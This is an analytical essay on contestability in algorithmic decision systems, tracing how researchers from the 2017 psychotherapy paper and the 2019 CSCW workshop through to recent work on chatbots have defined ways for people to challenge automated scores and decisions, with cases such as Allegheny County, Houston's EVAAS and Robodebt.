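Whether disputes correct more errors than review depends on who disputes and how often they are right. In an invented example, a clinic's software produces 1,000 scores, of which 100 are wrong. A supervisor who looks at all the scores but not the recordings catches 20 of the errors.

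The clinic now tries showing the counsellors the evidence behind their scores and letting them dispute any score they think is wrong. They dispute 60 wrong scores and 90 right ones. The supervisor examines all 150 disputes, accepts 50 of the 60 justified ones, and rejects the other 100. The table compares this with two other possibilities.

| Arrangement | Scores to review | Wrong scores among them | Errors corrected |
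|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor sees every score but no recordings | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Counsellors dispute 60 wrong scores and 90 right ones | 150 | 60 | 50 |
| Counsellors dispute 15 wrong scores and 90 right ones | 105 | 15 | 15 at most |
| The supervisor listens to 150 recordings chosen at random | 150 | about 15 | about 12 |

The disputes correct 30 more errors than plain review does. But if the counsellors dispute only 15 of the wrong scores, plain review corrects more, even if the supervisor accepts every justified dispute. At the original success rate of 50 out of 60, they would have to dispute 24 wrong scores to match the 20 that the supervisor catches without disputes. So it matters whether novices trust their scores too much to object.

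The smaller number of reviews is also misleading, because each one takes longer. If the supervisor needs one minute to look at a score and 30 minutes to examine a dispute, plain review takes about 17 hours and the disputes take 75. The clinic corrects more errors under the dispute procedure, but each correction takes an average of 90 minutes, compared with 50 under plain review.

The supervisor might also wrongly accept some disputes, each of which turns a right score into a wrong one. If he wrongly accepts 30 of the 90 unjustified disputes, the clinic gains a net 20 correct scores, the same as with plain review. A confident counsellor who argues well could make such mistakes more likely.

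The comparison so far is also slightly unfair to plain review, because the dispute procedure gives the supervisor evidence that plain review does not. The last row of the table corrects for this by having him spend the same 75 hours on recordings chosen at random. About 15 of the 150 scores he checks will be wrong, and he will correct about 12 of them if he is equally good at recognising errors. The counsellors' disputes give him a better idea of where to look. They lead him to 60 wrong scores, because in this example 40% of disputed scores are wrong, compared with 10% of all scores.

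A clinic with enough money could have him listen to all 1,000 recordings instead. That would take 500 hours and, at the same success rate, correct about 83 errors. It would also catch scores that were wrong in the counsellors' favour. The argument for disputes therefore depends partly on thorough review of every score being too expensive.

### When reviewers did correct the machine

The Allegheny study is the best evidence here that people can catch a machine's errors at work. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a technical fault gave it some wrong inputs. For example, a database query might return a zero for a family with a history of child welfare cases. Call workers then saw a score that was too high or too low, though usually only slightly.

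De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. They used data from January 2015 to December 2017 and excluded cases in which the workers had no discretion, which left 11,802 referrals. Workers still chose to investigate around 45% of referrals after the tool arrived, but they investigated more of the highest-risk families and fewer of the low-risk ones, so they had not simply ignored the scores.

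The workers had not followed the scores blindly either. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. If they had relied on the displayed score alone, the two rates would have been about the same.

They corrected scores that were too high less consistently. This was clearest in the highest-risk group, where they investigated 66% of all cases the tool labelled mandatory and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. The difference is modest, but each decision not to investigate required a supervisor's approval. The 57% is also not an error rate, because a family can need an investigation even if its risk score falls below the threshold.

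Later decisions suggest that the workers were often right. Among investigated families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the agency opened a case more than half the time when the displayed score was too low, but only 15% of the time otherwise. Because these outcomes exist only for investigated families, they can't show how many children the workers wrongly left out.

The workers may not have recognised the scores as wrong. They may have formed their own view from the call and the records, and given the score only limited weight. Their decisions would then have matched the recalculated scores better than the displayed ones because the records were correct. Either way, their freedom to disagree with the tool protected some families from its mistakes. But nothing in the study suggests that their separate corrections alerted anybody to the fault, and the tool kept producing wrong scores.

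De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions helped. The workers could consult the original records and had time to do so, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New workers who have always had a score may not develop the same skill, and the study doesn't show whether they would catch as many errors. The study was retrospective, so the researchers couldn't vary these conditions to find out which ones mattered.

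They also cite a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that people had calculated wrongly. The judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. So human review can work well for one kind of error and badly for another, and an organisation that measures only the overall success of review might not notice.

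### Would a means of challenge repair review?

The Allegheny results are evidence that human review has some value, and few advocates of contestability need to deny it. They need only show that review often leaves important errors in place, which the experiments on automation bias support. This doesn't establish that designing systems to let people challenge decisions is the right remedy, because there are other ways to improve review.

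One way to improve human review is to give reviewers the original evidence and enough time to read it, as in Allegheny County. Another is to warn them about automation bias. *Check the box!* describes a flight simulation in which participants who were taught about the bias and encouraged to verify the system's output did better than a control group. Adding a second reviewer may help less, since crews in the same study were as prone to the bias as people who decided alone. None of these measures requires giving decision subjects a way to object.

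Somebody also has to judge the dispute. The supervisor should be more careful when he has a particular moment in the recording to listen to and a colleague waiting for an answer. But if he trusted the score when he first reviewed it, he may trust it again when the counsellor complains.

Disputes and reviews also catch different errors. The call workers in Allegheny County were especially good at noticing when a family's displayed risk score was too low. A neglectful parent would have had no reason to challenge such a score, and the child might not have been able to. A county that replaced its workers' discretion with an excellent complaints procedure for parents could end up protecting fewer children.

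Forecasts pose another difficulty, because it is often unclear what would make one wrong. Suppose the authorities remove children from 20% of the families with a certain score. The score isn't wrong about the other 80%, since it expressed only a risk. A mother can show that the tool counted a hospital stay as truancy, but she can't easily show that her family's risk is really 5%. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which statistical models predicted such outcomes better than people did, and in which users knowingly gave up some accuracy for some control. More opportunities to overrule a forecast could therefore make decisions less accurate, even if people had a fair claim to be heard.

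A badly designed process for challenging decisions could also create a new moral crumple zone. If a clinic gives its counsellors a dispute button and one of them doesn't use it, a manager might treat her silence as agreement and blame her for a wrong score. She may have been too busy to listen to the recording again, or too junior to complain. Responsibility would then have moved from the people who built and bought the software to somebody with even less control over it.

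Contestability improves on human review most clearly when someone objects to the choices built into the system rather than to a single output. A mother might accept every fact in her record and still argue that repeated calls from a hostile neighbour shouldn't raise her score. A sympathetic call worker can disregard the score in her case, but only the people responsible for the model can change how it treats such calls for every family. Making call workers better informed or more sceptical would not by itself bring her argument to them.

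## What did the CSCW workshop of 2019 add?

The early design proposals mostly gave counsellors, lawyers and doctors ways to question software, and had little place for the mother in Allegheny County. The CSCW workshop of November 2019 extended the discussion to people in her position. Its organisers asked how lay users and regulators, as well as experts, might challenge a system, and named three obstacles: opacity, intellectual property and people gaming the system. They also promised a taxonomy of contestable systems, which does not seem to have appeared.

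### Earlier workshops at CSCW

CSCW researchers are familiar with disputes like one between a counsellor, her supervisor and a software company. By 2019 the conference had hosted workshops on two related subjects, and Min Kyung Lee of Carnegie Mellon University had helped to organise both.

In *Algorithms at Work*, Wagenknecht, Lee and colleagues (2016) proposed a one-day workshop in San Francisco on software that manages or depends on people's work. Uber's software, for instance, assigned passengers to drivers without considering the drivers' preferences. The organisers observed that people often present algorithms as objective and fair, which discourages others from questioning the algorithms' decisions. One of their many questions for designers was how to ensure that workers, customers and others have recourse when an algorithm is unfair.

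The second workshop, held in Jersey City on 3 November 2018, concerned people's influence over how systems develop. In *The Changing Contours of "Participation" in Data-driven, Algorithmic Ecosystems*, Lee, Brubaker and colleagues (2018) argued that a system can fail because the people it affects stop accepting it. They planned to write up the day as a "tactical toolkit" of cases, challenges and strategies, and they counted human-in-the-loop systems as a form of participation. But taking part in design does not replace a right to object later. A family that helped a county decide what its risk score should predict could still need to dispute their own score three years afterwards.

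### The 2017 paper on appeals

Kristen Vaccaro, then a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, and her adviser, Karrie Karahalios, had come to contestability through work on appeals. Vaccaro's CV lists their short paper, *Algorithmic Appeals*, under a 2017 US National Science Foundation workshop on trustworthy algorithmic decision-making.

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019) report in *Designing for Contestation* that Vaccaro and Karahalios examined three settings in which people can already ask for a review: the courts, credit scoring and insurance claims. They wanted to know how people challenge decisions in these settings and what difficulties appeals against algorithms would probably meet. They argued that to contest a decision, a person needs to understand it and also needs a system that supports her appeal.

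Challenging a decision works differently in each of the three settings. A court of appeal is separate from the judge whose ruling it reviews. In credit scoring, a borrower can often correct her data but not change the formula. An insurance claimant usually starts by asking the company that refused her to reconsider, so the first reviewer has an interest in the outcome. A counsellor who disputes her CORE-MI score is most like the insurance claimant, because she has to begin with the clinic that is evaluating her.

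Vaccaro and Karahalios started from institutions that already handle complaints, whereas Hirsch and his colleagues had started from a tool and asked what its users needed. Starting from institutions raises questions that designers can easily miss when designing a screen, such as who must answer an objection and what happens if nobody does.

### Two descriptions of one workshop

Vaccaro and Karahalios organised the 2019 workshop with Hirsch, Mulligan and Kluttz, which connected the work on appeals to the earlier work on psychotherapists and on professionals generally. The CSCW programme page, *Workshops* (2019), lists it for 9 November in Austin, Texas. Seven other workshops ran that day, including one on machine learning in workplaces and one on AI in healthcare, so contestability was one of several ways CSCW researchers were approaching the same systems.

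Two short descriptions of the workshop survive, and they give rather different reasons for holding it. One is in the programme, and the other is in the abstract of the organisers' five-page proceedings paper, *Contestability in Algorithmic Systems* (Vaccaro, Karahalios and colleagues, 2019).

| | Programme | Proceedings abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Whether systems are trustworthy and whether users are willing to engage with them | The values embedded in systems, and whether decision subjects see the systems as legitimate |
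| What contestability might do | Address these worries alongside transparency | Bring values to the surface, fit design and use to the context, and build legitimacy |
| Obstacles | Opacity, and the need to explain decisions while protecting intellectual property and human rights | Opacity, intellectual property and gaming |
| Planned result | A set of questions, and principles for answering them | A taxonomy, a better understanding of what contestability is worth, and a community of researchers |

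Making people more willing to engage with software is a weak reason to give them a way to challenge it. The novices who saw their CORE-MI reports seemed willing to accept the scores without one. A company could also increase that willingness by improving the layout, without fixing the software's mistakes.

Legitimacy seems a better aim, because it concerns whether people have good reason to accept a system's authority over them. A teacher may dislike a bad evaluation but still regard it as legitimate if she knew the standard in advance and had a chance to answer. However, the aim in the abstract is to establish legitimacy "among decision subjects", which researchers could measure by asking people how they feel, and a dispute button that changed nothing might then do well on both descriptions.

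The more important addition is the reference to embedded values, which covers objections such as the mother's complaint about her hostile neighbour's calls. The programme text doesn't mention them, perhaps only because it had to interest a wide range of possible participants in a few sentences. So the difference between the two texts is not good evidence that the organisers changed their minds.

### The three obstacles

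The abstract focuses especially on systems that are opaque by design. This is a different problem from that of neural networks, which even their developers may find hard to follow. Better techniques for explaining models can help people understand neural networks, but a company that wants to keep its method secret has no reason to use them.

The programme's example is software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, a prediction the defendant cannot appeal in court. Lyons and colleagues describe a similar conflict in Houston, Texas. The school district evaluated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical method for predicting students' academic growth, and ended some teachers' contracts partly because of the results. The company behind EVAAS refused to release its source code or method because these were trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union went to court. By Lyons and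 colleagues' account, they argued successfully that they could not "meaningfully challenge" the loss of their jobs without this information, and that this violated their constitutional right to due process.

People with enough authority can often remove the obstacle of trade secrecy. A school district can refuse to buy software unless the company will explain its scores, and a court can let an expert examine the method in confidence, but the teachers could do neither by themselves.

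Gaming is harder to deal with, because the information that helps a person contest a decision may also help her manipulate the next one. The predecessor of CORE-MI learned to associate the phrase "sounds like" with reflections. A counsellor who knew this could begin more of her sentences with the phrase and raise her score without listening any better. But she would need the same knowledge to show that the software had missed a good reflection because it lacked the phrase.

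Not every change of behaviour is gaming. A counsellor who asks more open questions because she has learned that they raise her score is doing what the tool's developers wanted. The risk of gaming is greatest where the software relies on a superficial sign of good work, which is also where people have the best grounds for challenging it. An employer who refuses to explain a score for fear of gaming may therefore be admitting that the score is easy to game.

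A remedy for one obstacle can make another worse. Lyons and colleagues suggest counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have changed the result. A lender might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with one fewer credit card. This gives her useful information while keeping the lender's model private, but it also teaches her to close a card before she applies again, whether or not this makes her more likely to repay.

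### From professionals to everyone else

Kluttz and colleagues had argued for contestability mainly as a way to keep professionals engaged with the software they use. The 2019 programme included the question of when and how "lay users, experts, regulators, and others" should be able to contest decisions, and the abstract also listed decision subjects. These groups would raise different objections. A Houston teacher could say that EVAAS had credited her with the wrong students. A regulator probably wouldn't know that, but could compare thousands of teachers and find that the method gave low scores to those who taught a particular group of children.

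They would also need different things from the designers. The teacher needs a short explanation of her own score and someone to hear her, while the regulator needs data on all the scores and the power to demand it. A lay user may first need to be told that software made a decision about her. An interface with a transcript to annotate, like the one proposed for therapists, would suit only some of them.

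At first this widening was more an ambition than a body of research. Two years later, in *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) still found that most work on contestability had concentrated on expert users. They began their own paper with the case of a non-expert user. Facebook required people to use their real names, and its software repeatedly suspended Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill. Lance Brown Eyes got his account back, and many others appealed too, but Facebook did not change its automated systems until the community turned to the press.

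### What administrative law could contribute

At least two of the workshop's position papers, the short essays that people submit to a workshop, are publicly available. One is by Lyons, Velloso and Miller of the University of Melbourne. Henrietta Lyons had trained in law and worked for Australian government agencies, and Tim Miller wrote the review of explanations that the Berkeley researchers had used. The three researchers proposed that designers learn from Australian administrative law, which governs official decisions about individuals, such as whether somebody receives welfare payments or a visa.

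They separated "designing for contestation" from "designing for contestability". Contestability, as they used the term, lets expert users explore a system interactively and correct it to improve its decisions. Contestation gives decision subjects a means of appeal, which need not involve using the software. The distinction was reasonable, since a visa applicant probably shouldn't be able to adjust the model that assesses her. But they cited the 2017 psychotherapy paper for contestability, and its proposal that therapists build a case for a supervisor is much closer to an appeal than to retraining a model.

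The authors picked out the features of the Australian system that help or limit a person who wants to contest a decision, and turned each into questions for designers. The main stages are these:

1. The person must have standing, which usually means that the decision affected her, and the law must allow a review of that kind of decision.
2. Good practice is to warn her before making an adverse decision and let her respond.
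3. The notice of the decision explains how to ask for a review.
4. She can request a statement of reasons, with the findings of fact, the evidence behind them and the reasons themselves.
5. The agency usually reviews the decision first. An outside body or a court may do so later.
6. The remedy depends on the reviewer. In a merits review, the reviewer decides whether the decision was right and can replace it. In a judicial review, a court decides only whether the process was lawful, and can send the decision back.

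If the Houston district had followed this model with a teacher whose score was too low, it would have told her about the score before ending her contract. She could have replied that two of the students credited to her had moved to another class in October, and asked for the evidence. A reviewer within the district could then have removed those students and recalculated her score. If the reviewer had refused, she could have appealed to someone outside the district.

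The last two stages raise the hardest questions for software. Lyons and colleagues ask whether a review by algorithm would produce the same decision. It normally will if the same program processes the same data, so a real review needs new evidence, a different method or a person. They also ask whether a decision subject may contest only her own result or also the inputs, the training data and the rules. A merits review suits the teacher's complaint about two students. It helps much less if a teacher accepts every figure in her record but thinks test results are a poor measure of teaching.

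For that reason, the authors stress that appeals are one part of a whole system of administrative law. An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about government, can find a pattern that no single appeal would reveal. The authors suggest that third-party audits could do this for algorithms. The wrong inputs in Allegheny County would have been a good subject for such an audit.

A formal right to appeal may also do little by itself. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed against a platform's decision to remove their content and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who didn't appeal didn't know how to, and others expected no reply. People who did appeal complained that the platform had given them no instructions, had never answered or had not let them reach a human. These complaints match the third and fifth stages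 of the Australian system quite closely, which is some evidence that the comparison is useful.

The framework was only a draft. Lyons chose the features from her own legal training and experience, and the authors came up with their questions by brainstorming. They said the paper raised more questions than it answered, and planned to interview experts and research what decision subjects need. The analogy also has a weakness that design can't fix. The law requires a government agency to answer an appeal, but may not require the same of a private company. The authors mention the European Union's data protection law, which creates a right to contest certain automated decisions, but it doesn't cover many systems and countries.

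### Fact-checkers as challengers and as targets

The other position paper, Emma Lurie's *Considering Contestability in Automated Fact-Checking Systems*, applied contestability to journalism. Lurie was at Berkeley's School of Information and later studied legal software with Mulligan. The paper looked at software that picks out statements worth checking and at claim-matching software, which links a new article to an already published fact-check.

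She compared the aims of the 2017 psychotherapy paper with the code of principles of the International Fact-Checking Network, and found substantial overlap. Her table lists the two sets side by side. Matching them item by item gives a more mixed result:

| Aim of the 2017 paper | Closest principle in the fact-checkers' code |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, through phased deployment and incentives for feedback | None |
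| Legibility, through explanations, confidence levels and traces of predictions | Transparency of methodology and of sources |
| Training that covers the system's limitations | None |
| Ways to question the system and disagree with it | Open and honest corrections |

The code's other two principles, nonpartisanship and openness about funding and organisation, have no counterpart in the 2017 paper. The two do overlap on explanations and corrections, which are arguably central to contestability. But knowing that they share these values isn't enough to work out how to build the software, and the code covers fact-checkers' conduct towards the public rather than the 2017 paper's subject, the design of software for professionals.

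With the first kind of software, fact-checkers would be the ones to challenge its suggestions. The most promising systems had precision scores of 0.23, so very roughly a quarter of the statements they selected deserved a check. In an early trial, a similar system overwhelmed fact-checkers with unhelpful suggestions. Lurie proposed showing which features had led to each suggestion, letting fact-checkers change the importance of those features, and giving them a simple way to disagree. Such controls may have limited effect, though. In an experiment she cited, users could move sliders to show how confident they were in the software's results, but they still trusted its original predictions too much. Lawyers with plenty of control over predictive coding had also seldom used it to question the software.

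In the case of claim matching, the challenge came from outside Google. From November 2017 to January 2018, Google's search results for some news publishers included a panel called Reviewed Claims, which linked their articles to fact-checks. Some fact-checks named the publisher, but software had matched about half of the fact-checks to the articles. Conservative publishers said that the feature treated them unfairly. They had no easy way to appeal, so they published angry articles, and the mainstream press covered the story. Google removed a few of the matches and then the whole feature, saying that it couldn't deliver the quality it wanted.

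Lurie analysed twelve of these articles and found five complaints:

- The fact-check had not found the claim false.
- The article was satire.
- The fact-check was about a different claim.
- The fact-check concerned a minor detail.
- The article only reported facts and made no wider political claim.

She thought that a robust appeals process could resolve all the complaints but the last. This seems right for the first and third, since a reviewer can compare the two texts. It is more doubtful for the fourth, because people who disagree about politics will often disagree about which details are minor. Still, an appeals process might have saved the accurate matches, which disappeared along with the bad ones.

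The affair also shows a problem with inviting everyone to object. A publisher has a strong reason to contest a correct fact-check of a false story, while a reader who would have benefited from the warning will probably never learn that it was removed. Lurie noticed that the Berkeley model focused on experts, although publishers and readers might have more at stake, and suggested that these systems should perhaps answer primarily to readers, who are the group least likely to appeal.

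She also asked whether a better appeals process might make people trust fact-checkers less, since most people don't seem to know that fact-checkers issue corrections. Her question raises a problem for the programme text, which presented contestability as a response to worries about trust. If fact-checks contain more mistakes than readers suppose, it would be reasonable for readers to trust them less, and a designer who judged the appeals process by its effect on trust would wrongly conclude that the process had failed.

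### The missing taxonomy

The taxonomy of contestable systems does not seem to have been published. Vaccaro's CV of April 2023 lists the workshop but no taxonomy, though the other organisers could have published one without her. The CV also lists two later papers on contesting social media decisions. One of them, *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, by Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, reports an online experiment with different forms of appeal.

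A useful taxonomy would probably have sorted systems by who may object, what they may object to, who decides and what can change as a result. Lyons and colleagues' questions cover most of this, but they are prompts for designers and don't categorize systems. The cases are also hard to sort simply. In automated fact-checking, for example, the same journalist may need to challenge one program and answer a challenge that another program has caused.

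A workshop can help people who have been working separately agree on names and questions, and this one put a designer of therapy software, researchers on professional work and researchers on appeals behind a single call for papers. It could not show that disputes correct more errors than they introduce, or that people would use a dispute procedure, because that takes experiments and studies of working systems. Workshop papers also face little scrutiny, and Vaccaro's CV describes hers as "lightly peer-reviewed". The organisers wrote both descriptions of the workshop before it took place, so the descriptions record what they hoped to discuss, not what the participants concluded.

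The workshop's influence on later research is hard to judge because its participants' later work might have happened without it. Vaccaro and Karahalios later studied how people contest social media decisions, but they had been writing about appeals since 2017. Lurie later worked with Mulligan, though both were already at Berkeley. Work by people who came to the subject through the workshop would be better evidence of its influence.

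## Did later researchers mean the same thing by contestability?

Later researchers used "contestability" for three different practices: experts correcting a tool while using it, people appealing the outcomes of decisions about them, and people disputing the system itself.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which Collins, Redström and Rozendaal (2024) discuss in *The Right to Contestation*, gave people reason to do all three. The welfare agency Centrelink compared people's benefits with their income in tax records, and sent them a debt notice if it seemed to have overpaid them by more than $1,000. It often relied on average income without checking what the person had earned while claiming. In 2016 the government removed human oversight.

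Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight over the whole year, so on paper she seems to have been earning that much while she was on benefits.

- **Correcting a tool in use** means that an expert who works with the software changes its output, and perhaps helps to improve it. An official might notice the gap in the woman's employment and enter her real earnings before the notice goes out.
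- **Appealing an outcome** means that the decision subject asks somebody to reconsider the decision about her. The woman might send in her payslips and ask the agency to cancel the debt.
- **Disputing the system** means that people object to its rules, its data or its use. They might argue that averaging is wrong for anybody with an uneven income, and that the agency should stop doing it. In 2019 people affected by Robodebt brought a class action, and the government announced that it would start repaying money in 2020.

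Success in one of these doesn't guarantee success in the others. The official can fix the woman's record without changing the formula, and she can win her appeal while other people keep paying debts they don't owe. A campaign might end the averaging, but she might still have to claim her own money back.

Collins and colleagues themselves move between these meanings. They describe contestability as the agency that a user needs, but the people who received Robodebt notices were not the software's users. They also compare contestation to repair. Farmers who replaced a part in a John Deere tractor found that the tractor would not run until an authorised technician approved the repair through the company's software. The comparison works well for experts and their tools but less well for appeals, because a farmer owns her tractor and can reasonably claim a right to fix it, whereas a welfare claimant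 doesn't own the formula and probably shouldn't be able to adjust it.

### How later authors read the 2017 paper

The confusion is partly about what the 2017 psychotherapy paper proposed. Lyons and colleagues, who used "contestation" only for appeals by decision subjects, read the paper as being about expert users of decision-support software. They were right that therapists are experts and that the developers wanted feedback from expert users. But CORE-MI scored the therapist's own work rather than advising her on a decision, so any decision it supported would have been her supervisor's.

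By 2021, Lyons no longer kept contestability and contestation apart. Collins and colleagues quote a definition of contestability that Lyons and Velloso gave that year, "the ability to contest, appeal, or challenge algorithmic decisions". In *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Milan Tahraoui summarise a model that Lyons and colleagues also published in 2021. In this model, a person learns of the decision and of her right to contest it, receives an explanation, and can trigger a review. Lyons would have called this process contestation in 2019.

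In 2022 the designer Kars Alfrink and colleagues read the 2017 paper as a proposal to let "human controllers", the people in charge of a system, step in before a machine's decision takes effect. Their reading is partly right about the timing, because a low score does not harm a therapist's career until a supervisor or an insurer acts on it, and she could dispute it before then. But the controller in this case is the supervisor, and contestability in the 2017 paper was meant to give the therapist some protection against what he might do with the score. Their reading also makes it hard to see how contestability differs from human-in-the-loop review.

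*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) similarly describes the 2017 paper as a case for human intervention to correct possible machine errors. It credits a later writer, Sarra, with adding the demand for a dialogue between decision subjects and controllers. But the 2017 paper had already proposed something close to this, with therapists giving supervisors their own account of a session.

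Mitra (2021), in *Provocation*, a short paper for a workshop on language technology, took the aim of contestability to be more accurate models. In Mitra's account, developers give a healthcare system to expert users and ask them for feedback. This fairly describes phased deployment, one of the 2017 paper's four strategies, but leaves out the reason for the other three. Accuracy cannot be the whole aim, because users would need contestability even if the model were perfect. The counsellor who told a drunk client not to drive would still need a way to explain a score that the software had calculated correctly.

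Mitra then extended the idea to online platforms, where many people have a stake in each result. Perspective, a Google tool that helped the *New York Times* moderate comments, had given the phrase "I am a gay black woman" a high toxicity score. The commenter might want to contest that score, and the moderator, reporter and editor might also want a say in how the tool works. Mitra suggested designing for four kinds of question: why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, what it would do if circumstances changed, and how to get a different result. These questions are useful, but a person can get answers to all four without anyone considering whether the system was wrong.

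Each of these readings has some basis in the original because the therapist had two roles. She looks like an expert correcting a tool when she uses CORE-MI to improve her work, but also like a decision subject with an appeal, since the score could affect her job. She could use a single note on the transcript to report a coding error to the developers and tell her supervisor that the score was unfair, so Hirsch and colleagues had little need to separate the two roles. In their abstract, they propose contestability as a principle for "systems that evaluate human behavior", and they don't specify which humans they mean by "humans challenging machine predictions". Their plan to monitor disagreements across many cases could even support a dispute about the system as a whole.

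In most of the later cases, including EVAAS and predictive coding, the user and the person judged are different people. Anyone who applied the 2017 paper's idea to such a case had to decide which of them it was meant for, and could quote the paper in support of either.

### A definition that covers a system's whole life

Alfrink and colleagues' own definition of contestability is much wider than their reading of the 2017 paper. *From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Pi and colleagues, 2024) restates it as AI systems being "open and responsive to human dispute and intervention throughout their lifecycle". A system is open if people can find out enough about it to object and have somewhere to take the objection, and responsive if the objection can lead to a change. The life cycle runs from deciding what problem the software should solve, through choosing data, building and testing, to everyday use and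 monitoring.

Under this definition, people could have contested Robodebt before it sent any notices. A welfare rights group might have seen the plan to average incomes and pointed out what would happen to seasonal workers. Testers could then have compared the averages with real payslips, and the agency could have dropped the method. Almada argued in 2019 for this kind of early challenge to design choices. Its advantage over appeals is that it could have spared people the debts altogether. But nobody can foresee every mistake, and the woman in the example didn't know she would lose her job, so she would still need a way to appeal.

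The definition also treats contestability as a relationship between decision subjects and the people who control the system. The two sides have to exchange arguments about the case, which goes beyond giving controllers a chance to step in.

Later summaries don't always keep that part. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* describes systems that are responsive to "human intervention" throughout their life cycle, but leaves out the word "dispute". A company whose managers could adjust its software at every stage would meet that description even if no outsider could object to anything. The paper also keeps the 2017 phrase about challenging machine predictions, but that phrase can't cover a dispute over whether to build a system, because there are no predictions to challenge before the system is built.

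### From one system to its supply chain

*From Stem to Stern* proposed another CSCW workshop, planned for November 2024 in Costa Rica. Its organisers, who included Alfrink and Lyons, thought research had concentrated too much on the design and outputs of AI within particular fields, such as content moderation. They wanted to look at the whole AI value chain, or supply chain, from extracting materials, building data centres, collecting data and developing models to the eventual effects on people and the environment.

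This brings in people with no connection to any particular decision. The proposal mentions activists in Chile, Ireland and the Netherlands who had protested against data centres, partly because of the centres' energy use and environmental impact. The organisers asked whether such protests belong in the study of contestable AI, and left the question open for participants.

Contestability is a property of a system, while contestation is something people do, often because the system offers them no way to object. In 2020 British students protested against an algorithm that had set their exam grades, with signs reading "Your algorithm does not know me". They contested the algorithm, but their protest doesn't show that it was contestable. The difference is even greater with data centres, because a town might have an excellent procedure for objecting to the building even though nobody can question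 the software inside it.

The supply-chain view is more clearly useful for working out who should answer a complaint. Several organisations may have contributed to one result, which Balayn and colleagues call the problem of "many hands". In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) describe a lawsuit in which job applicants sued Workday, which sells software for screening applications, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplied the software and that employers made the hiring decisions. The court rejected this argument, although the case was still unresolved when Pi and colleagues wrote. If a rejected applicant complained only to the employer, the employer might say that the software was responsible. A dispute button in the employer's recruitment system would not help her much if only Workday could change the model.

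### The criticism that research attends too much to features

In a 2025 article in *Frontiers in Communication*, Hirsbrunner and Kleemann make a different criticism of the research. They want it to move away from "system-specific features and mechanisms" and pay more attention to why people contest AI, how organisations handle criticism, and the law.

They base this on practice theory, a branch of social science that studies shared ways of doing things. According to Theodore Schatzki, one of its main theorists, people take part in a practice when they know how to do it, follow rules about it, and share a sense of what it is for. In a clinic, this means a counsellor needs to know how to challenge a score, and her challenge has to be legitimate under the clinic's rules. It also matters whether her colleagues see a challenge as part of good care or as an attempt to avoid criticism. Counsellors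 could therefore use the same comment box often in one clinic and never in another.

Hirsbrunner and Kleemann include whistleblowing and the rejection of AI among the practices that researchers should study. A software feature can hardly support these. For example, a slider that adjusts a program's confidence threshold is of little use to a police analyst who thinks her force shouldn't use the program at all.

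This criticism of the field is fair but somewhat overstated. The 2017 paper proposed training and continued monitoring, which are not simply software features. Hirsbrunner and Kleemann also credit Alfrink and colleagues with listing practices alongside features, so they are mostly asking for a change of emphasis.

Their evidence is limited too. They draw on their work in several development projects, especially a German one on AI for police intelligence, in which ethicists and legal scholars made up a third of the consortium, a larger share than in most projects. They acknowledge that practices of contesting AI are still emerging and are easier to imagine or propose than to observe. Their article is therefore more useful as a list of things to investigate than as an account of how organisations respond to challenges.

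### What does it mean to contest a chatbot?

Most earlier work assumed that software produces a score or a decision about somebody. A chatbot's answer may be neither, so recent work on generative AI has broadened the meaning of "contestability" further.

*The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (2026) uses "contestability by design" for interfaces through which users can easily audit and query a model's outputs. This is close to correcting a tool while using it, except that the user may have no expertise. For example, a tax adviser can tell when a chatbot has invented a deduction, but many of her clients can't.

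*Position* (2026) deals with AI answer engines, which search for material and write an answer from it. It proposes simple tests of contestability, such as whether users can trace a claim to a passage in a source, and whether the evidence comes from several websites. An "Alternative evidence" switch could show material that the first search left out. These features would help a reader who doubts an answer, but a restaurant owner who reads that her restaurant has closed when it hasn't could check the alternative evidence and still have nobody to report the error to. The tests measure a useful kind of transparency, but a system could pass them without anyone considering a challenge.

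*Infrastructuring Contestability* (2025) instead proposes that users set limits on a generative system before it acts. A user could choose a set of rules written by a "Fair Commerce" community, which might require that cancelling a subscription take no more steps than signing up. An AI that designs web pages would then have to obey that rule, even if a confusing cancellation page earned more money. This resembles informed consent or direct control more than an appeal, because the user chooses before anything has gone wrong. It lets communities influence a system's rules, but a person whom the rules fail would still need a way to object.

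Work on decision support with large language models is closer to the original idea. Some researchers combine these models with formal argumentation, in which a program sets out reasons for and against a conclusion so that a user can correct a faulty one. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) observes that earlier methods, notably one from 2025, allowed only "local" contestation, which concerns a single input and its output. It aims for "global" contestation, which applies to the model. A doctor's local correction could change the advice about one patient, while a global correction could change reasoning that also affects later patients, so any mistake she made would spread further too.

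Chatbots have also led to more familiar disputes. Pi and colleagues report that when Air Canada faced complaints about misleading answers from its chatbot, the company claimed that the chatbot "is a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". A customer in such a case needs the airline to accept responsibility for what its chatbot told her, rather than an interface for exploring the model.

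### The case for a narrower meaning

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Huang and Grote (2026) propose a much narrower meaning. For them, contestability means giving the person subject to a decision enough information to support a demand to reverse it. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove her case.

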